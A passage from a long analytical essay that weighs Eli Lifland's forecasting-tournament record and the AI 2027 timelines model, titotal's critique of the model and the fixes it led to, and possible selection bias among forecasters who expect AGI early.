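4. It adds up the results for all your questions. A question you skip counts as 0.

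A negative total means you beat the crowd. Good Judgment Open squares the gap for both "yes" and "no" and adds the two, so its Brier scores on yes/no questions are twice what the method in the earlier example with Anna and Ben would give. Answering 50% to every yes/no question scores 0.5 on Good Judgment Open.

Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens. The median forecaster says 60% throughout, which scores 0.32. Clara says 80%, which scores 0.08, so she is ahead by 0.24 a day. She gets −0.24 if she joined on the first day, but −0.12 if she joined halfway through with the same forecast.

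A good relative score takes some accuracy, some punctuality and regular updating. Old forecasts stay in the crowd's median until the forecasters change them, so someone who checks the news every week is partly competing against forecasts that others have neglected. INFER told its members that the most accurate forecasters update more often than average. Updating often is a virtue in a forecaster, but it helps less on a question like AGI, where a forecast has to be roughly right years before the answer is known.

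People have argued about whether a forecaster can climb the leaderboard by copying the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that this works if the site compares each forecaster with the average of everyone's Brier scores. The average of several forecasts scores at least as well as the forecasts do on average, so a copier gets a small gain on every question without knowing anything. BenRoesch, a Cultivate Labs developer, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that copying earns the same as not forecasting. The developer is essentially right about yes/no questions if the site compares forecasters with the median score instead. Forecasts closer to the outcome score better, so the median forecast also gets the median score, and copying it earns zero.

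Sempere and Lawsen also showed that the scoring rule isn't "proper", meaning that forecasters can sometimes expect a better score by entering a probability they don't believe. This can happen with a question that closes as soon as the event occurs. Say a question runs for two weeks, and the event can only happen at the end of the first week, with a 20% chance. Your first-week forecast determines your entire score if the event happens, because the question then closes, but only half of your score if it doesn't. The first week therefore counts twice as much if the event happens, and your best entry for that week is 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 33%.

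Sempere criticized the rule while winning under it as one of Lifland's teammates, so at least one member of the team understood the loophole by June 2021. There is no sign that Lifland used it, and a forecaster who cared about real probabilities would have had reason not to.

### What the questions asked

The platform's questions were meant to inform American policymakers. Lifland's scores on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site include 56 entries from the 2020 and 2021 seasons, on questions such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine, who would sit on the Chinese Communist Party's top committee, how many visas big technology companies would get, and what GameStop's share price would be on a particular day.

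Fourteen of the 56 questions have some link to AI, counting two about facial recognition. Several ask how many AI papers would appear in a given period, or what share of them would have some feature, such as a Chinese co-author. Others ask about job postings that require machine learning skills, Pentagon spending on AI research, funding for facial recognition companies, and how often news articles about AI would deal with privacy. None asks what an AI system would be able to do.

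| Subject | Entries | Better than the crowd | Total relative score | Average per entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linked to AI | 14 | 9 | −0.673 | −0.048 |
| Everything else | 42 | 30 | −1.963 | −0.047 |
| All | 56 | 39 | −2.636 | −0.047 |

He beat the crowd on 39 of the 56 questions, or 70%. Sempere and Lawsen observed that good forecasters tend to have relative scores of −0.05 or lower, and his average here is about at that threshold. He did equally well on the AI questions and the rest, as you'd expect if he used the same general skills on both, such as finding the base rate, reading the question carefully and checking for new data.

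His five best entries add up to −1.52, more than half of his net lead. Four of them were about China, including whether the politician Chen Min'er would join the top committee (−0.43) and how many Chinese chipmakers would face new export controls (−0.29). His worst was the share of a certain American visa that would go to Chinese nationals (+0.22). Large gains are only possible where the crowd is badly wrong or unsure, so a lopsided record like this is normal. Still, a couple of surprises in Beijing could have made his record noticeably less impressive. The 56 entries also amount to fewer than 56 independent tests, because the platform scored some long questions month by month.

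The tournament questions covered events months ahead, and sometimes a year or two. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative entries for 2020, the typical question asks for a total over a quarter or a half-year. One question with an unusually long horizon asked whether the government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025, and it closed in September 2023. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for AGI was about six years away.

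### How much the rank reflects taking part

The all-time board adds up scores, so a forecaster who beats the crowd by a little on many questions can outrank one who beats it by a lot on a few. At Lifland's average of −0.047 (lower is better), someone who answers 100 questions totals −4.7. Someone with twice that average who answers 40 totals −3.8 and ranks below them. Forecasting early on a question also helps, as does having joined in the platform's early seasons, because totals carry over between seasons.

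But taking part isn't enough to get to the top, because people who are worse than the crowd fall further behind with every question they answer. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative site, where lower scores are better, one member finished the 2021 season on +1.32 and ranked 328th out of 397. In 2024 the same member scored +0.02, almost the same as someone who made no forecasts, and came 86th out of 167. So about half the people on the board that year did no better than if they hadn't taken part. To come first, Lifland had to be better than the crowd and answer many questions.

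A leaderboard with few questions can mislead in the opposite direction. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard, as it stood in 2024, 12 of the top 20 had answered only one question, and one of those 12 ranked third. Lifland's absence from the top 20 doesn't count against him. His 14 AI-linked entries add up to −0.67, which would have put him fifth, so the board evidently leaves out most of those older questions. His all-time rank is much better evidence of skill than a place on that list would be.

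The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed the platform and kept the standings as an archive. Over seven seasons, 3,433 people submitted forecasts and the site scored 298 questions. Many of them must have dropped out quickly, since the largest season with a known figure, 2022, ranked only 450 people. First place out of 3,433 is therefore less remarkable than it sounds, because the competition was among a few hundred fairly active volunteers, of whom perhaps a few dozen were trying hard.

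### Samotsvety's results and Lifland's own

Lifland competed on INFER with Nuño Sempere and Misha Yagudin, the core of the Samotsvety team. In the 2020 season the team came first with a relative score of −0.912 (lower is better), while the second-best team had −0.062. In 2021 it scored −3.259, against −0.889 for the next team and −0.267 for the platform's "Pro Forecasters", whom INFER picked for their track records. It came first again in 2022, although its members had cut back their participation.

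These margins are large, but they don't mean that Samotsvety was twelve times as accurate as the professionals. The scores are relative to the crowd and add up over questions, so a team that answers more questions can build a larger lead. The figures also changed as late questions resolved. In September 2022, Samotsvety gave its 2021 score as −2.43, against −1.039 for the second team and +0.064 for the professionals. Its lead grew with these changes, which is a good sign because a lucky lead tends to shrink.

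The individual ranks of Samotsvety's members aren't fully independent evidence. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters in a contest have a reason to withhold useful information or share it only with teammates. Samotsvety members held the top four places on the all-time board in September 2022, probably partly because they pooled what they found.

Lifland came first in 2021, but his placing in 2020 is less clear. Samotsvety says its three members finished fifth, sixth and seventh that season. It also lists Yagudin as seventh and Sempere as a "top 5" forecaster, which leaves sixth place for Lifland. But Lifland's own entry, dated February 2024, has him first in both seasons, a claim that doesn't appear in the older version of the page. The site may have recalculated the scores, or somebody may have made a mistake. Sixth out of 152 is still an excellent result, so the discrepancy matters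 little for judging his skill, but it is a reminder that teams compile these biographies themselves.

His record on Good Judgment Open is good but less striking. His average Brier score there is 0.23, against a median of 0.301 for the same questions. On a yes/no question, 0.23 is what you'd score by putting 66% on the right answer, and 0.301 is what you'd score with 61%. Dividing his score by the median gives 0.76, so his error was about a quarter smaller than the typical forecaster's. Samotsvety gives the same ratio for eleven other members:

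| Member | Ratio to the median (lower is better) | Marked as a Superforecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jonathan Mann | 0.63 | Yes |
| Tolga Bilge | 0.65 | Yes |
| Misha Yagudin | 0.67 | No |
| Nuño Sempere | 0.71 | No |
| Gregory Lewis | 0.72 | Yes |
| Jared Leibowich | 0.73 | Yes |
| Sam Glover | 0.74 | Yes |
| Vidur Kapur | 0.74 | Yes |
| Eli Lifland | 0.76 | No |
| Greg Justice | 0.76 | No |
| Juan Cambeiro | 0.79 | Yes |
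| @belikewater | 0.82 | Yes |

Eight of the twelve have a better ratio than Lifland. The order in the table is only a rough guide, because they answered different questions and a low ratio is easier to get on some questions than on others. But the table helps in interpreting the "#1" in his biography. He was at the top on INFER, but on the other big site he was an ordinary member of a very strong team.

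The record is also fairly old. Lifland's Good Judgment Open figures are the same in the September 2022 version of Samotsvety's page as in the later one, so he had probably stopped forecasting there by then. The rank that the AI Futures Project quoted in April 2025 therefore mostly reflects forecasts he made from 2020 to 2022, before he specialised in AI timelines. Forecasting ability probably doesn't fade that quickly, but nobody was publicly scoring him on INFER-style questions about the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 when he made the forecasts that people now want to judge.

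### Is Lifland a superforecaster?

Alexander and the press have called Lifland a superforecaster, but he doesn't seem to be one in the strict sense. Samotsvety marks eight of the twelve people in the table as superforecasters, but not Lifland. The AI Futures Project's biography of him doesn't use the word either, and cites only the leaderboard.

The superforecaster title depends on more than accuracy. Sempere and Lawsen write that the company draws its superforecasters from the top 2% of Good Judgment Open. According to the site, becoming one takes "elite accuracy", good comments and collegiality. This helps explain why two people in the table have the title with worse ratios than Lifland's, while Yagudin and Sempere have better ratios and no title. Lifland may lack the title simply because he spent his time on INFER, where the company wasn't recruiting.

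So Alexander's description is loose, but it doesn't seriously exaggerate how well Lifland forecasts. It may still mislead readers, because most of what people know about superforecasters comes from research on those who hold the title, and those findings don't automatically apply to everyone with a high rank on another platform.

Lifland has himself played down tournament forecasting. Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elifland, he distinguished "Tetlock-style superforecasting", named after the psychologist Philip Tetlock, from long research projects that happen to end in a number. He said the first often means averaging the views of people who do it very part-time. He thought the two might complement each other, but that the research was generally more important to work on. INFER tested him on superforecasting, whereas *AI 2027*'s timelines forecast is a research project.

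### The FutureSearch forecasters

Lifland wasn't the only person with a forecasting record who worked on *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project credits FutureSearch, a forecasting company, with "independent forecasting for our timelines, takeoff, and revenue research", and thanks four of its forecasters, Tom Liptay, Finn Hambly, Sergio Abriola and Tolga Bilge. Bilge is also a member of Samotsvety, where his ratio of 0.65 is the second best in the table. He read a draft of the scenario as well, so he wasn't independent in the sense of being a stranger to the team, but he had every opportunity to hear the authors' case.

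In the timelines supplement, Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote the forecast with Lifland, gives a median of 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland's median is 2030, and the FutureSearch group's is a few years later, in the early 2030s. In the scenario, an American company builds one in early 2027.

The scenario's story and dates stayed the same because the timelines work came too late to change them. FutureSearch's later dates went into the supplement, where readers could compare them with the other forecasts.

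A reader who trusts *AI 2027* because of Lifland's tournament record has reason to expect the superhuman coder around 2030 or a few years later, with 2027 as a real possibility on the early side. Lifland's median was about three years later than the scenario's date, and the other forecasters the project brought in gave even later dates. Kokotajlo, whose view fixed the scenario's year, has no comparable scored record.

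## The case for judging the reasoning and not its authors

Readers can argue that they don't need either credential because they can check the reasoning themselves. Lifland and his co-forecasters published a write-up of the timelines model, their estimates for its inputs, and its roughly 300 lines of code. Whether the argument holds up doesn't depend on who made it, and a first place on a leaderboard won't fix a mistake in it. On this view, credentials are for people who can't check the work or don't have the time.

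*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025, supports this view. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who claims some familiarity with AI but no expertise, wrote it in spare time after going through the forecast's write-up and code. The critique is almost as long as the write-up, and it led Lifland to a coding error he had missed, which had made the model's median nine months too early. The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, reported that everyone agreed the critique was of high quality. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for it.

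Someone with neither insider nor tournament credentials improved the forecast by reading it carefully. Whether readers can do without credentials altogether depends on how much of the forecast they can check this way.

### The model step by step

Most of the argument is about the simpler of the model's two variants, the one based on METR's time horizons. It works like this:

1. Start from the longest tasks that the best AI of early 2025 completed 80% of the time. METR's figure was 15 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
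2. Estimate how long the horizon currently takes to double.
3. Choose the shape of the trend: exponential, faster or slower.
4. Choose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder, and read off when the trend gets there.
5. Add a few months for the company to make that AI fast and cheap enough.
6. Shorten the whole wait, because AI will speed up AI research along the way.

The code draws most of the inputs at random from ranges that the forecasters chose, repeats the calculation many times, and reports the spread of dates. This is where Lifland's and Jurkovic's inputs came from, going by titotal's account of the code and the project's own description:

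| Input | Value in April 2025 | Data or judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | Data, though the model ignored the measurement error |
| Current doubling time | 4.5 months (80% range 2.5 to 9) | Judgment about data: METR found 7 months since 2019, but about 4 since 2024 |
| Shape of the trend | Lifland: 45% exponential, 45% faster, 10% slower | Judgment |
| How much faster, in the faster case | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Judgment, with no range |
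| Horizon needed | Lifland 10 years, Jurkovic 1.5 months | Judgment |
| Speed-up from AI at the start | About 1.1 times | Judgment |
| Speed-up once the superhuman coder exists | Lifland 8.5 times | Judgment |

Only the first row is a plain measurement. The second is a choice between two readings of the same chart, and the rest are someone's estimates.

Lifland's preferred variant, "benchmarks and gaps", relies even more on judgment. It starts with a forecast of when AIs will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, then extends the time horizon a little, and then adds the forecasters' estimates of how long it will take to get from there to a superhuman coder. titotal found that the later steps take about 24 months in total on the forecasters' central estimates, compared with 18 for the time-horizon step. Nobody can check those estimates against data, because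 they describe a technology that doesn't exist yet.

### How far one input moves the date

The shape of the trend and the horizon needed are a good example because both are judgments and the arithmetic is short. At 2,000 working hours a year, Lifland's 10 years is 20,000 hours, which is 80,000 times the starting 15 minutes, or 16.3 doublings. Jurkovic's 1.5 months is 250 hours, or 10 doublings.

If every doubling takes 4.5 months, Lifland's requirement takes 16.3 × 4.5 = 73 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.6, and so on. The total for n doublings is 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1, which for 16.3 doublings is 37 months. Counting from April 2025, and leaving out steps 5 and 6:

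| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months: early 2029 | 29 months: autumn 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months: spring 2031 | 37 months: spring 2028 |

With Lifland's requirement, changing only the shape of the trend moves the date by three years. The two forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of 80, which moves the date by more than two years on the exponential trend but only eight months on the faster one. Someone who accepts the 10% figure behind the faster trend has therefore settled most of the forecast, and can be very wrong about what a superhuman coder needs without changing the date much.

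### titotal's objections to the curve

titotal's main objection concerns that faster curve. Since the doublings keep shrinking by a tenth, their total length can never exceed 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, however many there are. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years. Its end date depends only on the doubling time and the 10%, and not at all on how capable AI is at the start. Someone on Reddit changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the single likeliest date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. (The median did move, to 2035.)

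In its December 2025 *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project accepts the mathematics but says that nobody should change only the starting horizon. The forecasters think doublings get easier because the AI is getting more capable. An AI with a horizon of nanoseconds would be at a much earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer, so a user who lowers the horizon should also raise the doubling time. This answer is fair and removes the absurdity, but it also confirms that the date depends on two numbers. Lifland told AXRP that one of them, the 10%, was a crude choice that seemed roughly reasonable.

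titotal also argued that the data can't settle the shape. METR had 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other was still at a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with an argument behind it, and worked out when each would meet the two forecasters' requirements:

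| Assumption | Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Lifland's 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The recent fast pace, with each doubling taking 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The model's faster curve with Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The pace since 2024 simply continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
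| Progress levels off at a horizon of about 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of the six and didn't think them equally likely. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have fitted well on its own blog. So both sides accept that someone looking at METR's chart in 2025 could honestly have drawn any of several curves through it, and that the choice has to come from somewhere else.

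### What the forecasters conceded and changed

The error that changed the forecast by nine months was in the last step, the speed-up from AI. Lifland estimated that AI was making research about 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder arrived. The code interpolated geometrically between these values, so the speed-up at the halfway point was √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1.

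titotal ran this rule backwards in time, which is a standard way of testing a model, and got a speed-up of around 0.6 for 2022. That would mean AI tools had been slowing researchers down, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that they had made progress 3 to 30% faster. Lifland had meant to apply the rule only to the part above 1. Halfway there, this gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. The intended rule has AI helping much less in the early years, so the superhuman coder arrives later.

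Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already reported other faults, and the project paid him $500 as well. The AI Futures Project then calculated the combined effect of fixing everything Johnson and titotal had raised, plus some smaller fixes by its own forecasters. In the time-horizon variant with Lifland's inputs, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Correcting titotal's bug alone accounts for nine of those 27 months, so Johnson's corrections probably moved the median at least as far.

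titotal was right about several other things:

- The write-up argued that the gap between finishing a model and releasing it had shrunk, and counted this in favour of the faster curve. titotal pointed out that it implies slower growth, if anything, because the older models existed earlier than the chart suggests. Lifland removed the argument.
- The write-up fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen separately. The forecasters clarified this and dropped RE-Bench from their next model.
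- Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared a graph of the predicted trend and plotted new AIs on it as mild support for the forecast. The curve didn't come from the model. The forecasters apologised, and later found that the graph had a bug of its own.
- The "exponential" case also grows faster than exponentially once step 6 is applied. The forecasters added a note to say so.

Not all of the critique held up either. titotal first said the write-up left out the RE-Bench dates, then found them in a table and apologised. The forecasters also pointed out that the graph's curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's typical path. New AIs that kept up with the graph were therefore further ahead of the model than they looked, and using the wrong curve had understated the case for short timelines.

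Lifland himself found another mistake in the same step. He told AXRP that the old model assumed AI that doubles the speed of research would also double the speed of progress indefinitely. This ignores diminishing returns. Researchers use up the easy improvements first, so each later one takes more work. He gave this as one of the main reasons the newer model predicts later dates.

These corrections were possible because the reasoning was public. If Lifland had published only "2027 and 2028" along with his ranking, nobody could have discovered that the first number was two years too early by his own assumptions. But finding the errors took a physicist willing to write a critique nearly as long as the original. Most people who hear about the forecast will never open the code, so publishing it protects them only if other people check it.

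### Is a weak model better than none?

titotal wanted a model to have either a strong theoretical basis or a good match with existing data before anyone makes decisions with it, and found neither here. titotal had seen people base life decisions on *AI 2027* and thought they should prefer plans that work however AI turns out.

Lifland answers that people can't avoid assuming some timeline. Law students pay now for a benefit spread over a career, so someone who enrolls without considering AGI is in effect assuming that it is far off, while someone who refuses all long commitments is assuming that it may be close. In his first reply, writing as elifland, he called the model the "least bad" one available and noted that titotal never gave a probability for AGI by, say, 2030. He has a point, because even a plan meant to work under great uncertainty has to give the early dates some weight. titotal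 declined to offer an alternative model, saying it would be shaky too.

*The practical value of flawed models* calls titotal's critique phenomenal but still defends using flawed models. Its writer already distrusted the faster curve enough to set its probability to about zero when trying out the code. Lifland estimated that someone who rules out that curve but accepts everything else would still see a more than 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. A reader can therefore learn something from the model without trusting Lifland's intuition about the curve.

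### How Lifland chose the shape of the trend

Lifland used to give the exponential and faster trends equal weight. He told AXRP that in the later model he puts about 90% on faster-than-exponential growth and 10% on exponential or slower. This change alone would make his dates earlier, but the other corrections made them later overall.

If an AI is eventually better than humans at every coding task, however long, its time horizon will be infinite, because METR measures the length of tasks by how long they take humans. An exponential trend never reaches infinity in a finite time, so if such an AI ever arrives, the trend must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. METR's researchers have made this argument.

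Lifland also argues that doubling the length of tasks an AI can do should take less additional training when the tasks are already long. In his view, going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly means learning many separate pieces of knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly means getting better at planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes, skills that help with nearly every long task.

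titotal was sceptical. A week's job can often be done by an amateur following tutorials, while a year's job takes someone with years of experience, and today's AIs learn from examples, which are much scarcer for long tasks. titotal also doubted that horizons should go to infinity at all. The first argument survives this if one accepts Lifland's definition of success, but it only shows that the trend must bend eventually. It gives no date for the bend, and a trend that stays exponential until horizons reach several years would give much the same forecast as a plain exponential.

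So Lifland had to ask himself how strong the bend is. The AI Futures Project describes what he did. Without looking at what his answers would imply for the model, he estimated how hard some increases in time horizon are relative to others. He then worked out how much easier each doubling would have to be than the last:

- Comparing the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks, his answers implied that each doubling needs about 7% less effort than the one before. In working hours, the later step then needs roughly two-thirds of the effort.
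- Comparing the step from 1 to 4 weeks with the step from 1 to 4 years, they implied about 30% less per doubling. The later step then needs only about one-seventh of the effort.

No single percentage matches both answers. He settled on a median of 8% because 30% fitted past data badly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends. "Effort" here means effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Measuring effort this way allows for a slowdown in the growth of computing power, unlike a trend plotted against time.

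He was sensible to choose his inputs without seeing the dates they produced, because it's easy to drift towards inputs that give the date you already believe. But he was still relying on his own experience of coding projects, and nobody has done a four-year task of this kind hundreds of times and scored the results. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked whether a person with different intuitions could fit the same data and put the infinite horizon in 2045, Lifland called this an "unavoidable problem" until forecasters agree on a trend and on what its levels mean.

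His view has since gained some support from outside the project. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that progress is already well into faster-than-exponential growth on software tasks where the AI can easily test its own work. Those tasks suit AI best, so this is weaker evidence about the messier projects that a company's engineers also do.

### Kokotajlo and the one-year requirement

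Kokotajlo's clearest recent use of judgment was in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where he cut his median estimate of the 80%-reliability time horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one. He cited "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", an Anthropic model from early 2026. By then the milestone was the automated coder, which only has to replace a company's programmers. This is easier than the 2025 milestone, the superhuman coder, which had to match 30 copies of each programmer, all working 30 times as fast.

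He formed this personal impression of a commercial product almost two years after he left OpenAI. Anyone who used Opus 4.6 for a week could form a similar one, though someone who has worked on a team that builds such models may be better at telling what the model still lacks.

Kokotajlo's cut in the required horizon, from three years to one, matters less than it sounds. Suppose the best AI has an 80% horizon of one hour, the first doubling takes 5.5 months, as he thought before the update, and each later doubling takes 8% less time than the one before. Ignoring any speed-up from AI, a three-year horizon is then 45 months away. The update also shortened his doubling time to 4 months, mainly because METR's revised measurements and newly tested models showed a faster trend. That reduces the wait to 32 months, and cutting the requirement to one year reduces it to 30. METR's public data therefore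 shortened the wait by about a year, and his impression of Opus 4.6 shortened it by two or three months. (If every doubling took the same time, the cut would shorten it by about six.) His actual median for the automated coder moved earlier by about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Why the two medians differ

After that update, Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2030, two years later than Kokotajlo's. At the launch in April 2025, they were three years apart on AGI. Although they work in the same organisation, use the same model and discuss their forecasts with each other, the gap remains, and a reader commenting on the update asked what they disagree about. The update lists the changes in each man's inputs but doesn't explain the gap.

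Lifland and Kokotajlo's published inputs explain only part of the gap between their forecasts. Lifland puts the current doubling time at 4.5 months and Kokotajlo puts it at 4. In the example above, with a one-year requirement, this accounts for less than four months. If Lifland also still wanted a 10-year horizon, as he did for the harder milestone in 2025, the total difference would be about nine months, leaving more than a year unexplained.

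Some of that remainder probably comes from slower growth in computing power and staff. Lifland told AXRP that the companies can't keep expanding at the current rate for more than a few years. The slowdown doesn't affect a forecast in which full coding automation comes first, but if automation would have come slightly later, the slowdown delays it further. A modest disagreement about the inputs can therefore become a larger one about the year.

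The rest presumably comes from the adjustments each man makes after running the model. In 2025, Lifland moved his forecast later, mostly because he thought the factors he hadn't modelled were more likely to cause delay. Kokotajlo started from his 2024 median of 2027 and pushed it back by only a year in light of the following year's evidence.

Kokotajlo's short timelines predate his job at OpenAI, so it would be a mistake to attribute the gap to insider knowledge on one side and forecasting skill on the other. Experienced forecasters also disagree among themselves. *Comments on AI 2027* gives FutureSearch's median for a superhuman coder as 2033, three years later than Lifland's, although both had the same public chart and model structure.

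### What the forecasts owe to data, inside knowledge and skill

Lifland's move from the mid-2030s to about 2031 is the largest identifiable change in either man's view. He made it when METR published its time-horizon data and he built a model on it. Anyone could have made the same update from the same data. Part of the change may have been unwarranted, though, because his model at the time still contained errors that made its forecasts more than two years too early.

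Insider knowledge is most likely to matter where the model depends on facts about work inside an AI company, such as how much researchers gain from AI tools or how much better the best researchers are than typical ones at choosing experiments. For questions like the second, the forecasters relied partly on surveys. They also estimated how long a company's staff would take to get from a superhuman coder to the next milestone without using the coder, and Lifland told AXRP that some of these estimates came from Kokotajlo's ideas. They divided each estimate by the expected speed-up, so three years of unaided human work becomes about seven months at five times the speed. Kokotajlo's experience therefore has more influence on the predicted pace of progress after coding is automated than on the predicted date of automation.

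The AI Futures Project also considers the views of current employees at AI companies. It noted that some company researchers it respects expect automated AI research even sooner than Kokotajlo and Lifland do. It reasons that if nobody at the companies thought full coding automation possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do expect it is some evidence for it. The project gives this little weight because many other researchers have longer timelines.

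Lifland's skill as a forecaster is easiest to see in how he treated the model's output. He published a median of 2030 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, although the time-horizon variant gave August 2027. After he and the critics corrected that variant, its median was very close to the date he had chosen without knowing about the errors. A reader who trusted his overall judgment would have been closer to the corrected figure than one who trusted the published model. This is one case, he may have been lucky, and the match is not evidence of when a superhuman coder will arrive.

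## Whether the forecasters were selected for, or drawn toward, short timelines

Many of the model's inputs are judgments, so it matters why the people making them expect AGI so soon. Most experts expect it much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May 2026. Panelists were asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Here AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A year earlier, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, even though they were forecasting AI at the level of top experts.

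The forecasters may have short timelines because they know more or reason better. But people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to work at AI companies, and working there may lead them to expect it even sooner. A project about imminent AGI may also recruit people who already believe in it. And readers may hear only about the forecaster whose old scenario came true, not about those whose scenarios did not. These effects would not make an early forecast wrong, but they would make it weaker evidence than it looks.

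### Optimists choose to work on AGI

*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, from AI Impacts, the research group where Kokotajlo once worked, sets out the basic argument. A person's timeline depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as a generally optimistic temperament. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic are more likely to work on AGI in particular, so experts will give earlier dates than randomly chosen people who had learned just as much. The argument applies only to forecasts that rest on personal judgment, but the earlier breakdown of the timelines model showed that this forecast mostly does.

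In public predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades before the median AI researcher in other subfields. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the gap at about five years among the most optimistic people in each group and at least sixty among the least optimistic. But the sample is small and old. The statements made since 2000 include 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and 12 from everybody else, and the comparison describes opinion as of 2015.

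The AGI researchers might also have been better informed. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* compares how each explanation would affect the spread of answers. If AGI researchers were underestimating how long their own projects take, all their waiting times might shrink by the same fraction. If selection explained the difference, their answers would look like the early end of everyone else's. If expertise explained it, they might have ruled out some dates that others still considered. All three explanations would produce similar graphs that roughly fit the data.

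AI Impacts still thinks the optimists account for most of the error, because they are the smaller group. In an invented example, a hundred equally well-informed researchers expect AGI in 40 years on average, and the ten most optimistic, who average 15 years, leave to work on it. The remaining 90 average (4,000 − 150) / 90, or about 43 years. The leavers are 25 years below the original average, and the rest are only 3 above it. The example assumes that the ten differ from the others only in temperament. If they left because they had understood something the others missed, a reader should move towards their estimate.

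Kokotajlo already had short timelines when he joined OpenAI, so "he predicted this in 2021" and "people inside OpenAI expect this" are largely the same opinion and shouldn't count as two separate reasons for an early date.

### What working at an AI company does to a forecast

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere. Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, while the academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas to overcome. The four who, like Kokotajlo, had left a company were divided.

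The interviewees offered several explanations for this. One of the four who had left said that people inside the companies remember what the models could do two and four years earlier, and remember the sceptics' arguments from those years, which turned out to be false. That sounds like learning from experience. Others said that "deep believers" move from universities to the companies, which is selection again. Sceptics pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. Current employees also said that their leaders bring up AI improving itself and encourage them to discuss it. This could spread good information or just conformity, and Kokotajlo warned that company staff tend to adopt the majority's views.

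Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through recommendations and professional contacts. They asked about the path to automated research rather than when it would arrive. The interviews show how the two camps think, but they can't establish how much employment affects anyone's timeline.

Kokotajlo's own dates give a rough check on whether working at OpenAI drew him toward short timelines. Between 2021 and late 2023, by which time he was at OpenAI, his median moved from about 2029 to about 2027. Measured from 2023, that shortened the wait by a third, from six years to four. Outsiders also shortened their forecasts over roughly the same period. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, few of whom can have worked at OpenAI. In October 2023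 they gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, compared with 2060 in the previous year's survey. That shortened their wait by 35%, from 37 years to 24. The definitions differ and Kokotajlo gave none in 2021, so the close match is partly luck, but he doesn't seem to have moved much more than people following the same news from outside.

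Larger surveys also find less of a divide between industry and everyone else than the interviews did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which launched the panel mentioned above, reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked how likely it was that by 2030 the world would be closest to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The middle half of the AI experts put the probability between 5% and 20%, and the middle half of the economists between 7% and 20%. Views differed far more within each group than between groups.

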